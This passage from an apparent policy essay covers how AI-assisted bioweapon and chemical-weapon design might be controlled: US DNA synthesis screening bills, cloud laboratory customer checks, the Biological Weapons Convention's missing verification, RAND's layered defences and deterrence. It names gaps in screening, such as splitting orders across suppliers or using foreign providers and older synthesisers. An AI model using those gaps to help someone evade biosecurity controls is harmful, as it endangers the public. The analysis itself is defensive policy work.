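The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act would close much of this gap. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the bill on 29 January 2026 with the backing of Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make suppliers screen both orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The bill would apply to every supplier selling to US customers and would include audits and adversarial tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal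 gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. Fleetwood's *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens*, a newsletter article hostile to the bill, quotes maximum penalties of $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations.

Congress had not passed the bill by 12 November, when NTI urged its sponsors to combine it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and aim for enactment early in the next Congress. Both bills will lapse if they have not become law when the present Congress ends in January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Until a bill becomes law, the main US controls on DNA orders rest on executive policy, which a later president can change.

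### What screening cannot catch

Screening software works best when a dangerous sequence resembles a known one. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that fixed lists will not be enough once people can design new organisms fairly easily, although it says this is well beyond today's best AI systems. Screening by function is meant to solve this problem, but the function has to be predicted from the sequence, and the prediction may be wrong.

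Google DeepMind researchers have proposed SynthID Bio, an experimental watermark that a developer can embed in designed proteins, according to Hindustan Times. It could help trace a design to a cooperative developer's model, but the lack of a watermark would prove nothing about a design from any other model.

Each supplier also sees only its own orders. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the US policy but told *Science* that important parts of its wording remained vague and that a determined buyer might deal with several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall noted that laboratories can modify organisms without ordering synthetic DNA, and that the duty to block unauthorised jobs applies only to new synthesisers. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older machines but does not require it.

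DNA suppliers abroad are another problem. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, measured by number of companies rather than amount of DNA sold, and warns that customers could send their orders to countries with weaker rules. It proposes discussing screening at the planned US–China talks on AI, because screening places little burden on AI developers and neither government has a strong reason to oppose it. Screening seems more achievable than a joint ban on AI searches, since inspectors can test a supplier with a harmless order that imitates a dangerous one.

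DNA screening does nothing about synthetic poisons. The weapons designer's molecule generator produces small molecules, which chemists don't make from DNA. Governments already control some chemicals used to make known weapons, but a new molecule may not be on any list and may need only ordinary starting materials. Customer checks at contract laboratories would matter more for chemical weapons.

### Checks at remotely operated laboratories

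A cloud laboratory such as Ginkgo's could offer equipment and skilled work to someone who has neither. Its operator would also be well placed to notice misuse, because it sees the materials, the order of the experiments and the results, while a DNA supplier sees a sequence and a delivery address.

A legislature could require the operator to verify each customer's identity and employer, ask for a plain description of the project, and compare that description with the instructions. The operator could approve routine work automatically and stop anything involving a controlled agent or an unexplained test of toxicity. The software that checked GPT-5's designs at Ginkgo did not check their purpose, so the operator would have to ask customers about it separately.

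When a cloud laboratory orders DNA for a customer, the supplier may see only the name of a respectable laboratory. The laboratory should therefore pass on the name of the person who will control the experiment, so that the supplier can check that person's identity. If an AI agent places the order, the name should be that of whoever runs the agent, since the supplier can't usefully check the background of software.

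These checks would be weakest against a customer with a real university post and a plausible medical project. If such a customer divides the work among several contractors, staff at each one should be able to report concerns to an official who also sees reports from the others.

### Why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors

Governments with their own laboratories don't need a commercial supplier's permission. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids them to develop biological weapons, but its members have never agreed on a way to check compliance.

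When governments negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention around 1970, many thought biological weapons had little military value, and the United States had just renounced its own. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. Verification was also technically difficult because a small sample of a microbe can grow into a large quantity within days, and vaccine makers use much the same equipment as a weapons programme. The negotiators accepted a ban without inspectors. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

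In November 2022, Russia asked the Security Council to set up an investigation into its allegations about laboratories in Ukraine, after members of the Biological Weapons Convention had failed to support them. Only China voted with Russia, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. The UN Secretary-General can separately investigate the alleged use of a biological weapon, but an investigation that begins after an attack can't enforce a ban on designing the weapon.

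From 1995 to 2001, the convention's members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The negotiations collapsed, and the members did not discuss verification in a dedicated working group again until after their 2022 review conference.

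The American criticism was partly right, since a government could have left a secret laboratory out of its declaration. But inspectors with strong powers have exposed a hidden programme. In 1995, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient used to grow microbes, than its hospitals could plausibly need. Iraq then admitted producing biological weapons. Few governments would voluntarily accept the powers those inspectors had, which the Security Council imposed after Iraq was defeated in a war. An AI search also uses no growth medium, so the same method would detect the production of a weapon but not the use of AI to design one.

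In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He didn't explain how it would work. AI could help compare governments' declarations with trade records, satellite images and scientific papers, but it would not give inspectors access to laboratories, and about half the convention's members don't file the annual declarations. Other governments would want to know who had built the system, what data it used and whether they could check an accusation for themselves.

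The proposal had not become a working system by spring 2026. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, described using AI to support verification as largely untested and, in some cases, politically contentious. They found that governments had not yet used AI tools even for their reports under the convention. They saw more immediate uses in finding inconsistencies in a government's own reports and helping national regulators review laboratory records.

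The members' working group on strengthening the convention had hoped to finish by the end of 2025, but in March 2026 Smith, Brockmann and Bromley still described a verification mechanism as a future possibility. The members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Their next review conference is due by the end of 2027. An enforceable AI ban for states would probably have to start with a smaller group willing to accept inspections, much as Iran accepted a ban on simulating nuclear explosives in a deal with six other countries.

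### Layers of control

RAND's August 2026 strategy starts from the assumption that someone will get past any single safeguard. Its nine measures fall into four groups:

| Aim | Number of measures | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict information and AI tools | 3 | Safeguards for open models; managed access to sensitive systems |
| Restrict materials | 1 | Wider screening of biological products and their buyers |
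| Detect misuse | 2 | Monitoring the use of AI models; sharing warning signs between companies and governments |
| Deter an attack | 3 | Early warning; identifying the attacker; rapid response to an outbreak |

Several layers of enforcement can together stop most attempts even if each layer is weak. Suppose, using invented figures, that four layers each stop 40% of the attempts that reach them, and that their failures are independent. About 13% of attempts (0.6⁴) would get through all four, and a single layer would have to stop 87% to do as well. But a state laboratory with its own AI models, staff and DNA synthesiser might avoid three of the four layers, and 60% of its attempts would then get through. Real layers can also fail together, for instance if they all rely on the same list of dangerous sequences.

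RAND accounts for this difference by matching defences to attackers. Cutting off materials and information may stop a person with few resources. For states and well-funded groups, RAND puts more weight on detection and on making an attack costly or unlikely to succeed. The interviewer on RAND's podcast noted that the strategy concentrates on events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, so it is a poor guide to chemical weapons or smaller attacks. RAND also says that some of the measures will take years to build, and that several would lose their effectiveness if the United States acted alone.

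Guerra, the lead author, says the aim is "managed access and not blanket prohibitions". Her objection is stronger against a ban broad enough to keep vaccine researchers from using good tools than against a narrow offence that leaves them alone. Axios points out that restricting access may also slow science down by keeping data from the public.

A ban would also strengthen some of the layers. If searching for a weapon is a crime, the police can ask a judge for a warrant before the designer has bought anything, and a prosecutor can charge him without waiting for an attack. A cloud laboratory that refuses his project can point to the law if he sues for breach of contract, and its staff know what conduct to report. Without an offence, a warning shared between companies might only get his accounts closed.

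The value of a ban as a norm is harder to measure. The Biological Weapons Convention made it shameful for a government to admit to having biological weapons, and none now does, but the Soviet Union ran its largest programme after joining. A norm may persuade scientists to refuse or report banned work and help other governments agree on sanctions, but it is weak protection against officials who expect to keep the work secret.

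### Whom penalties can deter

A penalty works only on someone who fears it and thinks they might receive it. Research on ordinary crime has generally found that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence.

| Possible offender | Most promising penalty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| University or funded scientist | Loss of research money | No effect on private projects |
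| DNA supplier or model publisher | Fines and exclusion from the market | Cheap to ignore if inspections are rare |
| Weapons designer working alone | Prison | He may not expect to be caught, or may not care |
| Company abroad | Loss of customers in countries with the ban | It may sell elsewhere or give its software away |
| State | Sanctions and public exposure | Secrecy, allies and the Security Council veto |

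A DNA supplier's financial incentive to screen orders depends mostly on its chance of being caught if it doesn't. If a firm that skips screening has a 2% chance each year of receiving the Senate bill's maximum fine of $750,000, its expected loss is $15,000 a year, probably less than it would pay one person to review orders. If regular test orders raise the chance to 50%, the expected loss is $375,000. Congress could therefore achieve more by paying for the tests than by doubling the fine.

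A long prison sentence is less useful against someone who plans a mass attack and may not expect to survive it. Arresting such people early and refusing to supply them with materials offer better protection. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, observed that terrorists and other non-state attackers have repeatedly attempted biological attacks, but with limited success because the weapons are hard to build and use. Suppliers that refuse to provide materials help keep these weapons hard to build.

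CNAS attributes states' restraint largely to biological weapons being unwieldy and imprecise. If AI made the weapons more precise, that reason would weaken, and restraint would depend more on fear of punishment. RAND's deterrence measures are meant to create some of that fear by leading governments to expect that investigators would identify them as the attacker. A government also has less to gain from an attack if it expects its target to detect the outbreak early and produce a vaccine quickly.

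Efforts to punish the use of chemical weapons set a discouraging precedent. After a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, more than twenty countries expelled over 150 Russian officials. Two years later, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill, and the OPCW confirmed that he had been exposed to a nerve agent of the same family, in a form that was not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. Russia denied responsibility for both attacks. The expulsions may have deterred other governments, though nobody can observe this, but they evidently did not end poisonings of this kind. Both cases also became public only because somebody had used the weapon, and other countries would have had much less to punish if a government had only designed one on a computer.
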